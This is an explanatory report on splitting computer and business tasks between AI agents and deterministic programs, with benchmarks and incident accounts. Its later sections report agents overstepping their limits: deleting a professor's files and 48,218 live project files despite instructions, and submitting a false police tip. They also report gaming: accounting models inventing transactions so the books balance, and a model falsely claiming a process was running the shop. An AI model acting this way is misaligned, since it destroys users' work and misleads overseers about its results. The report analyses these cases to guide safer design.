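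Frequent changes can also remove the saving. With the figures from *Compiled AI*, a program rewritten every ten transactions would use 960 tokens per transaction, more than the 552 for a direct call. Calling a model for each document may be better when the layout is different nearly every time, with code checking what the model extracts.

Rules that nobody can state are harder to handle. One procedure in Xu and colleagues' tests included an instruction for staff to "use your experience" to decide whether a mismatch in a business's details was a typing error or a sign of a made-up company. ARTIC raised GLM-4.7-Flash's success rate on that procedure from 48% to 64% by fixing the surrounding steps, but it couldn't supply the missing judgement. In Qiu and colleagues' open-ended science tasks, their system and an ordinary agent both failed at problems such as growing plants and working out inheritance.

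Writing a workflow as a program can expose contradictions in its rules. At Alibaba, more than 90% of 53 workflows passed their initial tests within five rounds of discussion between a person and a model. Some of the rest contained conflicting business rules, which their owners had to resolve before anyone could write the program. That delay can be useful, because an agent given the same rules might follow one on one run and the other on the next without anyone noticing.

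A program for a rare task may never save enough to cover the cost of writing it. García-Carrasco and colleagues' programs needed between 31 and 50 runs to recover the cost of the logs and the writing, but there were only 24 to 27 cases of each task. The largest saving was about 0.4 cents per run, so it would take more than 24,000 runs to save enough in model costs to pay for an hour of review at 100 dollars. An occasional task is usually better left to an agent if errors would be minor. If a mistake would be serious, as in an annual tax return, a tested program may be worth writing even for one run a year.

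A system that uses programs for common tasks and an agent for the rest has to decide which program, if any, fits each request, and that decision can be wrong. El Yadouni and Li set a strict threshold for matching because a missed match leads only to one ordinary agent run, while a false match could carry out the wrong procedure. They did not measure how often their matching was right, although one of their programs requests money.

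## Running a model in place of the program

An agent that handles a rare task still works on an ordinary computer, where programs store the files and draw the screen. Some researchers and developers have taken the most extreme approach, replacing those programs with a model that generates the next screen, web page or stored record itself.

### A desktop without an operating system

Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralOS*, describe a model that imitates the desktop of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The user moves a mouse and types as usual, but no operating system runs behind the picture. The model produces each frame in four steps:

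1. It takes in the cursor's position, the mouse clicks and any keys the user presses.
2. A recurrent network combines this input with the previous frame and updates its state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it carries from one frame to the next.
3. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise, draws the next frame from that state and a map of where the cursor should be.
4. The new frame becomes the "previous frame" for the next round.

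If the user creates a folder, nothing goes onto a disk. Once its window closes, the folder exists only in the network's numbers.

The training data consisted of about 1,000 hours of half-minute desktop recordings with four applications. A Claude agent controlled the mouse and keyboard in 2,000 recordings, and a program made random movements, clicks and keystrokes in the other 120,000. The random recordings were necessary because a model trained only on the agent's recordings learned to close a window when the cursor approached the close button, even without a click.

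NeuralOS places the cursor with an average error of 1.6 pixels horizontally and 1.4 vertically on a screen of 512 by 384 pixels. People who watched a real and a generated clip side by side, each up to 20 seconds long, were barely better than chance at picking the real one.

The model was much less accurate when the screen had to change substantially, such as when a menu opened. Rivard and colleagues sorted these changes into 73 kinds, and the model produced the right kind 37.7% of the time. Some mismatches were only differences in timing, such as a window that closed a few frames late. The model also had trouble showing the exact characters a user typed in a terminal.

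To test the model's memory, Rivard and colleagues created a folder, closed the file manager and opened it again later. The folder was still there in 52% of cases after 64 frames and 62% after 256 frames (about 17 seconds of recorded time). When they had not created a folder, the model showed one at most 3% of the time. The model retained information over a longer gap than any in its training, but a user would still lose more than a third of new folders and have no disk to search for them.

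### Neural computers

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, want to make the model itself the computer, with processing, memory, input and output all in one learned state. They write each step as

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t, u_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim G(h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current screen, $u_t$ is the user's input and $h_t$ is the state. The function $F$ updates the state, and $G$ gives a probability for each possible next screen. The symbol $\sim$ means the system draws the next screen at random from those probabilities.

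The researchers adapted a video generator, Wan2.1, into separate models of a text terminal and a graphical desktop. They trained one version of the terminal model on about 1,100 hours of public recordings and another on about 128,000 scripted sessions. For the desktop, they collected about 1,400 hours of random activity, divided into a slow set and a fast set, and 110 hours of Claude carrying out tasks. Training on the 110 hours of Claude's activity produced more accurate screens than training on either random set, though both were larger.

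| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cursor position on the desktop | 98.7% accurate |
| Characters in the terminal | 54% accurate |
| Whole terminal lines, exactly right | 31% |
| Arithmetic problems in the terminal | 4% correct |
| The same kind of problem with a rewritten prompt | 83% correct |

The cursor result depended on training with pictures of the cursor, since coordinates alone gave 8.7%. The 83% for arithmetic is weak evidence that the model can calculate, because a rewritten prompt can supply the answer. About half the arithmetic captions used in training also contained the answer. Zhuge and colleagues interpret the gain mainly as a sign that the model can display an answer it is given.

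On this test, OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71% of the problems right and Google's Veo 3.1 got 2%, so one model's low score does not establish a limit for all video models. Zhuge and colleagues tested their own models by replaying recorded prompts and actions, so the results don't show how the models would perform when a live user reacts to their mistakes.

### Web applications without application code

A web application normally has code for each kind of request, such as showing a list or saving a form. *Why write code if the LLM can just do the thing?*, by the developer samrolken (November 2025), describes a contact manager that has no such code and instead sends every request to a language model. The model has three tools, which query a database, return a web page and record users' feedback. The forms worked and the contacts persisted, but the pages looked different from one request to the next.

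*Thoughtware* applies the same design to a library catalogue. The table compares the delay and cost of these systems with *Thoughtware*'s rough figures for conventional software.

| System | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralOS | About 55 milliseconds per frame | One H100, a data-centre GPU, for each active user |
| Contact manager | 30–60 seconds per request | 5 cents per request |
| Library catalogue | 1–5 seconds per page | 0.1–1 cent per page |
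| Conventional web application | Milliseconds per page | Almost nothing beyond the server |

Suppose 20 people each open 200 pages a day. With the contact manager, they would together spend 200 dollars a day on the model, and each would wait 100 to 200 minutes. With the library catalogue, they would spend 4 to 40 dollars, and each would wait 3 to 17 minutes. According to a daily.dev summary of its documentation, the contact manager is 300 to 6,000 times slower than a conventional application and 100 to 1,000 times as expensive.

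Both applications keep their records in an ordinary database. *undt* is a web application with neither code nor a database. Its documentation warns that such a site "contradicts itself on the second click", so the server keeps pages consistent by giving the model a short history of each visitor's requests and any notes the model wrote for itself. Restarting the server erases the history and the notes.

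### Presentation and stored state

An error in presentation affects what someone sees now, while an error in stored state affects every later step that uses that state. This helps explain why NeuralOS was much better with cursors than with folders. The mouse supplies the cursor's true position for every frame, so an error in one frame doesn't have to affect the next. The user creates a folder only once, and the model has to retain that information through hundreds of updates.

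Errors in stored state can accumulate quickly. One of the example prompts in *serve llm*, another improvised web application, has the model preserve users' shopping lists by rewriting every item in each response. Suppose a list has 50 items, and the model copies each one correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. After 20 pages it has made 1,000 copies, and the chance that all were correct is 37%. If the model changes "milk" to "cream" on the third page, it will copy "cream" onto the later pages.

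If a database holds the list and the model only draws the page, each page still has about a 5% chance of showing an item wrongly. But the model draws the next page from the correct list again, so the user can fix the error by reloading.

Keeping data in a database is not enough to protect it if the model can write to it freely. In both the contact manager and the library catalogue, the model writes its own database commands. A command meant to change one person's phone number will change everyone's if the model leaves out the condition that selects the person. *Thoughtware* acknowledges that the model may make mistakes in database commands and that giving it direct access is not secure.

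The library catalogue also stores users' feedback in a file that the model reads before every later request. If one person asks for larger buttons, everyone gets them, and a misunderstood comment can change the application's behaviour until someone edits the file. To prevent this kind of drift, Zhuge and colleagues propose that ordinary use should never silently change how the machine behaves, and that any such change should require an explicit update.

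A safer intermediate design lets the model generate the interface while ordinary code controls the data. People often like generated interfaces. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports up to a 72% improvement in human preference over ordinary chat. *Generative UI* (2026) describes a model that builds an interactive page from a single prompt in about a minute. Raters strongly preferred its pages to plain or formatted text, although the paper describes the model as less competent than human designers.

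For an expenses page, the model could choose the layout and leave a marked space for each amount, and a program would fill in the amounts from the database. Each button would call a fixed function that checks the user's permission and the proposed change. A poor layout would then waste time without altering a claim. If the model wrote the amounts itself, it could show 940 dollars instead of 990, and a manager might approve the wrong payment. Even a page with the right amounts can cause mistakes if the "approve" and "reject" buttons swap places between visits.

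### Exact programs inside a transformer

NeuralOS and the neural computers learn approximate behaviour from recordings. Other researchers choose a network's weights so that it follows exact rules. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* showed that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out a computer's basic operations if it runs in a loop.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends this approach to programs written in a subset of C, including Snake and a Sudoku solver. Formulas set all the weights, so the network needs no training. On each pass through its eight layers, the network reads one instruction and its data, calculates the result, writes it to memory and selects the next instruction. It does all its arithmetic by subtraction, and Turkcan checked the subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

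The last layer prevents small errors from accumulating. Each bit in memory should be exactly −1 or +1, but rounding and the network's approximate data lookups can shift it slightly. The layer moves any value within 0.1 of −1 or +1 back to the exact number, so 0.96 becomes 1 before the next instruction starts. NeuralOS cannot correct its state this way because its numbers have no fixed set of permitted values.

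*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer, built at the company Percepta, that runs C programs for millions of steps. The transformer reads the program's instructions as tokens and writes out a record of each step. Lookups would normally slow down as this record grows. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) explains that Percepta represents memory addresses as points on a curve, so lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. Searching a million entries takes around 20 comparisons instead of a million.

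Percepta's system produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, according to daily.dev. Even if each token completed an instruction, the system would be over 30,000 times slower than a processor core that executes a billion instructions a second. Some designs need many tokens per instruction. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes one in which the token count grows in proportion to how many bits the computer uses for each number, or to the square of that if the program multiplies or divides.

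Exact circuits can also be added to an existing language model. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two small models without training. On 1,200 six-digit problems, IBM's Granite model got 99.17% right and Alibaba's Qwen model got them all right. Training the same models on 12,800 examples instead gave accuracies of 42.2% and 61.7%. Granite's remaining errors disappeared when the added circuit used higher-precision numbers. The circuits never switched on by mistake in 11,134 tests on other text.

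*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several processors and a file system that developers have built into Qwen models. These projects show that a transformer can execute deterministic steps, but if the model misreads 990 as 940, exact addition still gives the wrong sum. A model can also get exact sums by calling an ordinary program, so the built-in version is mainly useful when no such program is available or the model can't pause to call one.

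### Whether models will absorb most software

Zhuge and colleagues argue in detail that a sufficiently capable neural computer could take over work now split between operating systems, applications and agents. People would program it with instructions, examples and demonstrations as well as code. It could learn from recordings of people using computers, which are far more plentiful than well-written programs. They present this as a long-term possibility and don't expect conventional computers to disappear soon. Meijer's *Virtual Machinations* similarly describes language models as "end-user programmable neural computers".

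Cost and delay are weak long-term objections to this view because both have been falling. If prices fell a hundredfold, the contact manager in the office example would cost 2 dollars a day. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that models could eventually generate large programs in milliseconds. One commenter on samrolken's post pointed out that people also accept some variation from one another, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go in ordinary language and usually arrives.

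The opposing argument holds even if models become fast and reliable. If the rule for a task is known, such as how to total a column, a perfect model can only match the program's answer, and it does far more computation to get there. Faster models also make that program quicker to write. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) measured the benefit of doing computation-heavy work in advance. When a large model first wrote down its knowledge and a small model used it to answer questions, the average response time fell from 4,465 milliseconds to 518.

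Much of the disagreement is about how much software consists of known rules. Another commenter on samrolken's post argued that people are good at handling some complex problems that millions of lines of code have failed to solve. Models may well take over that work and replace many menus and forms that exist only because older programs couldn't interpret ordinary language. A payroll calculation is different because its users want the same rule applied every time.

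Zhuge and colleagues' requirements for a mature neural computer include reproducible behaviour, reversible changes and records that people can inspect. They also suspect that it will need discrete operations and verifiable computation. A neural computer that met all these requirements could run payroll safely, but an ordinary program already does that on cheaper hardware.

Running a model in place of a program makes more sense for occasional tasks, including those with few users. *Thoughtware* suggests it for internal tools with little traffic.

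## Everyday computer tasks, sorted

Most people will keep their ordinary programs and let a model operate them. The table applies the three questions to twelve common tasks. The agent in these examples can use one person's mail, files and browser.

| Task | Undo | Check | Cost of an error | Way of execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Easy, since nobody else has seen it | The writer reads it | Minutes of rewriting | Run directly |
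| Summarising | Easy, until someone acts on it | A reader compares it with the original | Usually small, but large for health or money | Run directly if read for interest |
| Searching | Nothing to undo, but the search terms reach an outside company | The user opens the results | A missed source | Run directly |
| Sorting mail | Move the message back | The user looks through the folders | An overlooked bill | Run directly, without deleting |
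| Renaming and moving files | Reverse the list of changes | A program compares the files before and after | Lost time, or an overwritten file | Propose and check |
| Deleting files | Possible while a bin or backup keeps them | A program checks the location, and a person decides whether the files matter | From nothing to years of work | Propose and check |
| Editing a shared document | Version history, until others use the new text | Colleagues see the marked changes | Others rely on a wrong figure | Propose and check |
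| Changing a calendar | Easy for private entries, but guests have already had a notice | A program finds clashes | A missed appointment | Run directly if private, otherwise propose and check |
| Sending a message | None | A program checks the address, and a person reads the text | From embarrassment to a leaked secret | Propose and check |
| Buying | Cancel or return, often for a fee | A program compares the order with the request | Up to the full price | Propose and check |
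| Submitting a web form | Rarely possible | A program checks the format but not the truth | From a wasted minute to a false statement to the police | Propose and check |
| Spreadsheet arithmetic | Restore the old values | A formula gives the exact total | A wrong payment or tax return | Program only |

### Drafts, summaries and searches

If a model drafts a tenant's email to the landlord about a broken boiler and adds a threat to withhold the rent, the tenant can delete the sentence in seconds. If an agent has already sent the email, the landlord has the threat in writing, and the tenant can soften it with a second email but can't take it back. Gmail's "undo send" holds each message for up to 30 seconds, so it doesn't help a tenant who has left the agent working alone.

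A summary does no harm until someone acts on it. If a summary of an article about sleep leaves out a caveat, someone reading it out of interest loses almost nothing. The same kind of omission could injure someone who is using a summary of two leaflets to choose a painkiller. For example, ibuprofen leaflets warn people who have had a stomach ulcer, and a summary could omit that warning even if every sentence in it were accurate.

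Reading the leaflet takes about five minutes. If one summary in 200 omits a warning that applies to the reader, and the leaflet always reveals it, reading the leaflet is worthwhile when missing the warning would be worse than losing 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. A bleeding ulcer is far worse than that, while forgetting a detail about sleep is far less serious. The model can still help by quoting the passages on ulcers, doses and other medicines. A program can check that the quotations match the leaflet but not that the model found every relevant passage, so the reader still needs the leaflet or a pharmacist.

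Searching changes nothing on the user's computer, but it can disclose private information. An agent that has just read a medical letter might put the patient's name and diagnosis into the same search. An agent with no access to private files is safer for searches on sensitive topics.

### Mail, calendars and shared documents

Sorting mail suits a model because rules for what matters are hard to write and a misfiled message is easy to move back, provided the user notices it. At 50 messages a day and an error rate of 1%, the model misfiles about one message every two days. Most will be unimportant, but one may be the final reminder for a bill. A fixed rule that keeps mail from the bank, the doctor and the tax office in the inbox prevents the most serious errors.

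The agent also needs limits on which actions count as sorting. Unsubscribing lets the sender know that someone reads the address. Gmail permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the spam folder, so reporting a message as spam can lose it.

Moving a reminder in a private calendar affects nobody else, but moving a meeting with eight guests sends eight notices. Moving it back sends eight more, and someone may have already booked a train by then. A program can reject a time that clashes with another entry, but it will accept a wrong time if the slot is free.

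Many shared-document editors can show an agent's changes as suggestions until someone accepts them, so colleagues can see which words would change. Version history alone gives weaker protection, because a colleague may copy a wrong figure into a budget before anyone restores the earlier version.

### Files with and without a history

A file with version history can look identical to one without it, and an agent uses the same commands on both. In November 2026, version history let William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, recover files that Claude had deleted. *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper Al Watan, reports that Baude asked Claude to correct the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, he found a message from Claude acknowledging that it had deleted his final syllabus for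 autumn 2026 and his lecture notes from 2023. It had found one wrong page reference but had not finished the corrections. Claude suggested looking in Dropbox, an online storage service, where Baude recovered all the files.

Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or how it reached his files, so the cause is unknown. The request was for a minor edit and did not call for deleting anything, but the agent could delete files, so the worst possible result was much worse than a wrong page number. Letting the agent change only the old lecture notes would have protected the syllabus. A program could also have compared the notes before and after the edit, since only the page numbers should differ, but it could not have confirmed that the new numbers were right without the pages they refer to.

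A developer reported a larger loss in a September 2026 Reddit post that has since disappeared. Nobody has independently confirmed the account. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock options data, and told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a set of copied files for testing.

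*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an existing script could not update the mirror, so Claude Code wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. Of the 55,550 files it deleted, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live project files, which the developer lost in 103 seconds.

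The developer had a copy and a version history, but neither was separate from the live files. The copy's links pointed to the originals. The history was in a `.git` folder inside the project, so the script damaged it too. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy on a remote server.

The script went through about 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in, and Claude Code reported the problem only after the script had finished. The ten earlier successes were too few to be good evidence of safety.

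The deletion was deterministic, because the script was an ordinary program that would have followed the same links on every run. Claude Code ran it on live files before anyone had tested it. A safer script would have caught all 48,218 files by first listing what it was going to delete, finding the true location of each file, and stopping if any were outside the mirror.

When an agent deletes a folder, the choice of command can matter as much as the choice of folder. Futurism reports that Nick Davidov, a developer, says he asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to organise his wife's desktop. By his account, its script ran `rm -rf` on a folder it had wrongly treated as empty, deleting family photos from nearly two decades. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without using the bin. `rmdir` deletes only empty folders, so it would have returned an error and left the photos in place.

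To rename or move files, the model can write a list of old and new names, and an ordinary program can make the changes. The program can reject the list if two files would end up with the same name, because one might overwrite the other. It can then confirm that every file still exists with the same contents. Running the list backwards undoes the changes. The model may still put a photo in the wrong holiday's folder, but the user can move it whenever they notice.

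### Purchases and web forms

Many purchases can be reversed. EU law, for example, lets consumers cancel most online orders within 14 days, though not tickets for an event on a set date. A program can also compare the item, quantity, address and total with the user's request, which would catch an order for two cartons of batteries instead of two packs.

Whether a person should also confirm the order depends on the price. Suppose the agent orders the wrong thing 2% of the time, a quick look catches 90% of those errors, and an uncaught error wastes the whole price. For a 50-dollar order, the look saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 50 dollars, or 90 cents. For a 3-dollar order, it saves only about 5 cents. If the look takes 30 seconds and the user values an hour at 20 dollars, it costs about 17 cents, so confirmation is worthwhile for orders above about nine dollars. Asking only above that price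 also spares the user many requests that they might learn to approve without reading.

A web form is a message to whoever runs the site, so the user usually can't take it back. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about one of the murders (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), and disclosed the incident publicly two days after that.

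A site can check that a form has a valid email address and no empty fields, but a false tip can pass both checks. Fortune reported that this tip ended up as spam. A detective who took it seriously could have wasted days on it or raised a family's hopes.

Anderson reports that Anthropic disclosed a separate case in which its model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. Telling an agent to stop is therefore weaker protection than giving it a browser that can't submit. The agent can fill in a visa application, for example, and leave the applicant to read and submit it. Some sites save each answer as the user types, so for sensitive forms it is safer to have the model prepare the answers in a separate document.

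### Excel's COPILOT function

Spreadsheets often mix arithmetic with text that needs interpretation. Excel's COPILOT function, which Microsoft introduced as a preview in 2025, used GPT-4.1 mini to interpret the text. For example, a user could type `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)` into a cell to label each of 99 comments.

Besides summaries, Microsoft recommended the function for making up sample data, classifying or tagging entries, and writing short texts such as product descriptions. It advised using native formulas for calculations and for finding a value in a table. For the table search, it recommended XLOOKUP, which returns the entry matching a given name or number. It also advised against using the function for financial reporting, legal documents or recent data.

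Microsoft warned that the function might return different results when Excel recalculated the sheet. Ordinary formulas that use those results can then change too. Suppose a shop owner uses the function to label 99 reviews and COUNTIF, a native formula, to count the negative ones. If a recalculation changes three labels from neutral to negative, the count rises from 31 to 34, although no review has changed and COUNTIF has counted correctly both times. Microsoft's remedy was to paste the labels back as plain values. This also lets the owner correct a wrong label by hand without losing the correction later.

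Microsoft gives no reason for removing the function on 14 September 2026. Results already in a workbook remain as stored values, but a cell now shows the error #NAME? if it recalculates. Pasting old labels as plain values before their cells recalculate preserves them.

A user who wants a model's help with a total can still ask it to write the SUM formula. The formula may, for example, stop at row 99 when the data ends at row 100, but the user can see the range in the cell and correct it once.

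### Settings that make a task safer

Version history can make an edit or deletion reversible if the history is complete, the user can restore files from it, nobody has acted on the change and the agent cannot delete the history. Baude's Dropbox history met that last condition, but the developer's `.git` folder did not. The history may also expire. Dropbox's basic plan keeps deleted files for 30 days, so a loss unnoticed for two months is permanent. Before giving an agent access, a user can delete a test file and try to restore it.

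Working on a copy protects the originals only if the copy contains no links to them and the agent can't reach them another way. Cross argues that telling an agent not to touch a file protects the file less reliably than denying the agent write access. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that on Windows it requires WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. When the agent finishes, the user can compare the copy with the original before replacing anything.

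The agent can save messages as drafts for the user to send. Gmail's permission for managing drafts also allows sending, so the program that connects the agent to the mailbox must omit the send command. The user should check the recipient and attachments as well as the wording, because a well-written message can still disclose a secret if it goes to the wrong person.

Before a purchase, the user should confirm the order on the shop's checkout page, which shows the actual item, total and delivery address, because the agent's summary might leave out a delivery charge or a subscription that renews. A card with a spending limit reduces the loss from an unconfirmed order, but it does little to stop small repeated charges. An unwanted subscription at 10 dollars a month costs 120 dollars a year without exceeding a limit of 50 dollars per payment.

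## Enterprise operations, sorted

A firm's processes are longer than one person's errands, and a single process often needs all three kinds of execution, so the table splits each operation into steps. The last column gives the limit on undoing a mistake.

| Operation | Run directly | Propose and check | Program only | Limit on undoing an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger posting and month-end close | Finding the documents | Choosing accounts, estimating unbilled costs | Adding up balances, locking closed months | A second entry corrects the books until someone relies on them |
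| Payroll and tax | Sorting staff questions | Reading timesheets and contract changes | Calculating pay and tax | Staff may have spent an overpayment |
| Payments | Sorting incoming invoices | Extracting amounts | Sending the money once | The recipient may refuse to return it |
| Access rights | Finding the relevant policy | Suggesting a role for a new employee | Granting, expiring and removing access | Nobody can unsee data |
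| Database changes and deletion | Exploring a copy without private data | Writing the change | Backing up, running the change, restoring | The backup may not work |
| Software deployment | Drafting internal release notes | Writing code and tests | Building, releasing in stages, rolling back | Rolling back code doesn't recall orders it sent |
| Document classification | Tagging files for search | Labels that set a deadline or deletion date | Deleting files when their date arrives | A missed legal deadline may be final |
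| Customer refunds | Sorting complaints by subject | Judging whether a photo shows a fault | Eligibility under written rules, amount, payment | A refused customer may never come back |
| Fault diagnosis | Reading logs, listing possible causes | Restarts and changes of settings | Required safety steps | A restart can destroy the evidence |
| Report drafting | The first draft | Commentary for outside readers | The figures | Readers may already have acted |

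Whether a step belongs in the stochastic or the deterministic column can depend on how its result is used. If a model tags a supplier contract as a newsletter, an employee searching for it loses a few minutes. If the same tag sets the deletion date, a program may delete the contract years too early.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes on 1 December: "My kettle leaks. It came about three weeks ago and I want my money back." The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery and unwanted goods within 14.

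1. A model reads the message and returns the item, "kettle", and the reason, "faulty". Its summary can be worded differently on each run, but these two fields need to be right.
2. A program finds the order in the customer's account. It shows a delivery on 12 November, a price of 60 dollars and no earlier refund.
3. The program counts 19 days since delivery and applies the 30-day rule.
4. It refunds 60 dollars to the original card, using an idempotency key so that a retry can't pay twice.
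5. The model drafts a reply, and the program fills in the amount.

If the shop makes 10,000 such refunds a month and the bank's confirmation goes missing for one in 200, retrying without a key would refund 50 customers twice and cost the shop $3,000 a month.

The program can still refuse a valid claim if the model misreads the complaint as a change of mind, because the 14-day limit then applies. A person should therefore review refusals before they go out. If there are 800 a month and each takes two minutes, the reviews take about 27 hours a month. Staff also need discretion to make exceptions, for example when a customer was in hospital on day 30.

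If the model decided eligibility, two customers with the same facts could get different answers. Wrong charges and refunds were already the most common violation in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

The reply can also create an obligation. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told him and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. A safer system copies the policy's wording into the reply.

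### Recent tests of accounting work

*Priced, not passed* (2026), a November study set in Brazil's digital tax-reporting system, measures errors in money. Filing the records unchanged led to an average loss of 23,617 reais, and fixed rules reduced it to 17,230. Flagging everything raised it to 28,367, about 20% more than doing nothing. An accounting agent therefore has to beat the fixed rules, and finding many errors isn't enough if it also raises many false alarms. The study has no evidence on how closed models from the leading labs would perform.

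In other recent tests, models mostly got the amounts right but often chose the wrong accounting treatment. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) asked models to write ledger entries for cryptocurrency transactions. In the best of three attempts, the quantities were right every time and the main amounts were right 97.8% of the time. But the best model produced a fully correct entry within three attempts on 56.78% of tasks. Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong account or leaving out a line.

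*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies at month-end. Accountants wrote the tasks, which included matching two sets of records and posting supplier bills. Each model tried every task eight times.

| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of grading criteria met | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks fully right at least once in eight runs | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
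| Tasks fully right in all eight runs | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

These figures understate how well models would do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues kept tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly. The average task also had almost 14 criteria. A model that met each of 14 criteria 95% of the time, independently, would get the whole task right only 49% of the time. The agents also couldn't ask a colleague questions, as a junior accountant would.

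Among 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, none failed mainly because of a tool call, and faulty reasoning was the main cause in 59–79%, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A more elaborate agent program, which validated tool calls and blocked repeated ones, raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. To catch the donor error, a program would need a record of which permissions the charity held.

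Vendors report higher scores on narrower work. ERP News describes an April 2026 benchmark in which models exceeded 90% accuracy at classifying transactions and writing journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close. The best of 42 models scored 84.2% overall in the August rerun, DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). DualEntry sells accounting software, so a firm should treat these scores as a reason to run its own test.

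### Letting the ledger add up

In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a program calculates the totals instead of the model. They gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for journal entries and a final balance sheet. They scored each model's balance sheet, then fed its journal entries into an ordinary ledger program and scored the resulting balance sheet.

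For four of the six models, the ledger program's balance sheets were right 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the model's own. DeepSeek Chat got 6.7% of its own balance sheets exactly right, while the program got 47.3% right from the same entries. No model got more than 46% of its own balance sheets right. Some of the models were small or old by late 2026, but better ones would still gain nothing from doing the addition themselves.

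The ledger can't show whether an entry cites the right documents. In a smaller set of tests with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong ones. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points. A program should therefore compare the amount, date and supplier in the cited document with the entry.

Tumpati and colleagues also showed models the differences between their balance sheets and the ledger's, and let them revise once. Exact balance sheets became 30 to 33 points more common in three model families. But some bundles contained deliberate contradictions, such as an invoice whose lines didn't add up to its total, and the right response was to report the problem. With the feedback, smaller models identified these contradictions 13 to 52 points less often. This may be because asking a model to remove differences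 encourages it to make the numbers agree when it should stop.

### How models forced the books to agree

Models had already done this in AccountingBench, a test Penrose Labs published in 2025 using a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models closed the books month by month, and Penrose compared their balances with a certified accountant's.

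Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. These models recorded some transactions before they understood the source data, then struggled to correct them. Lee's *AI In Accounting* reports that some weaker models couldn't close the books for even one month, and that models tended to record money when it moved instead of when the firm earned or owed it.

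The models kept passing the monthly checks while their books got worse. Penrose, quoted in a discussion thread on frontpage, says they invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones to make the totals match, which its instructions had explicitly forbidden. The models could write and run their own Python tools, so a lack of exact arithmetic doesn't explain the behaviour.

One invented entry can cause other errors. Suppose a firm's bank account holds $48,200, but its books show $47,600. The missing $600 is a customer's payment for an invoice that the firm has already counted as income. The correct entry marks the invoice as paid. If the model invents $600 of consulting income, the books match the bank balance, but the firm has counted the income twice. The invoice also still looks unpaid, so next month the firm sends a reminder to a customer who has already paid.

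The balance check never catches this error. A stricter program would match each line on the bank statement to one entry and one document, and let the model leave unexplained differences for a person to resolve.

Two totals can match and both be wrong, even when nobody has made up a figure. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, a law firm had recorded 23,500 dollars of lawyers' fees as an expense instead of as money advanced for a client. The client-advance account and its supporting list both wrongly showed zero. Muse Spark 1.1 treated the match as evidence that the account needed no adjustment.

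### Whether early errors always grow

AccountingBench tested 2025 models, and later evidence on long tasks is mixed. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi K2.6's came from mishandling earlier work. The largest group was steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong earlier result.

*StoreBench* (2026) found no such decline for most models. Seven models ran a simulated shop for 365 days, with orders, returns and fines. Four scored between 0.966 and 0.976, well above their averages on short tasks, though the long test used a different agent program. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.496 because in four of nine attempts it claimed that a background process was running the shop, and waited.

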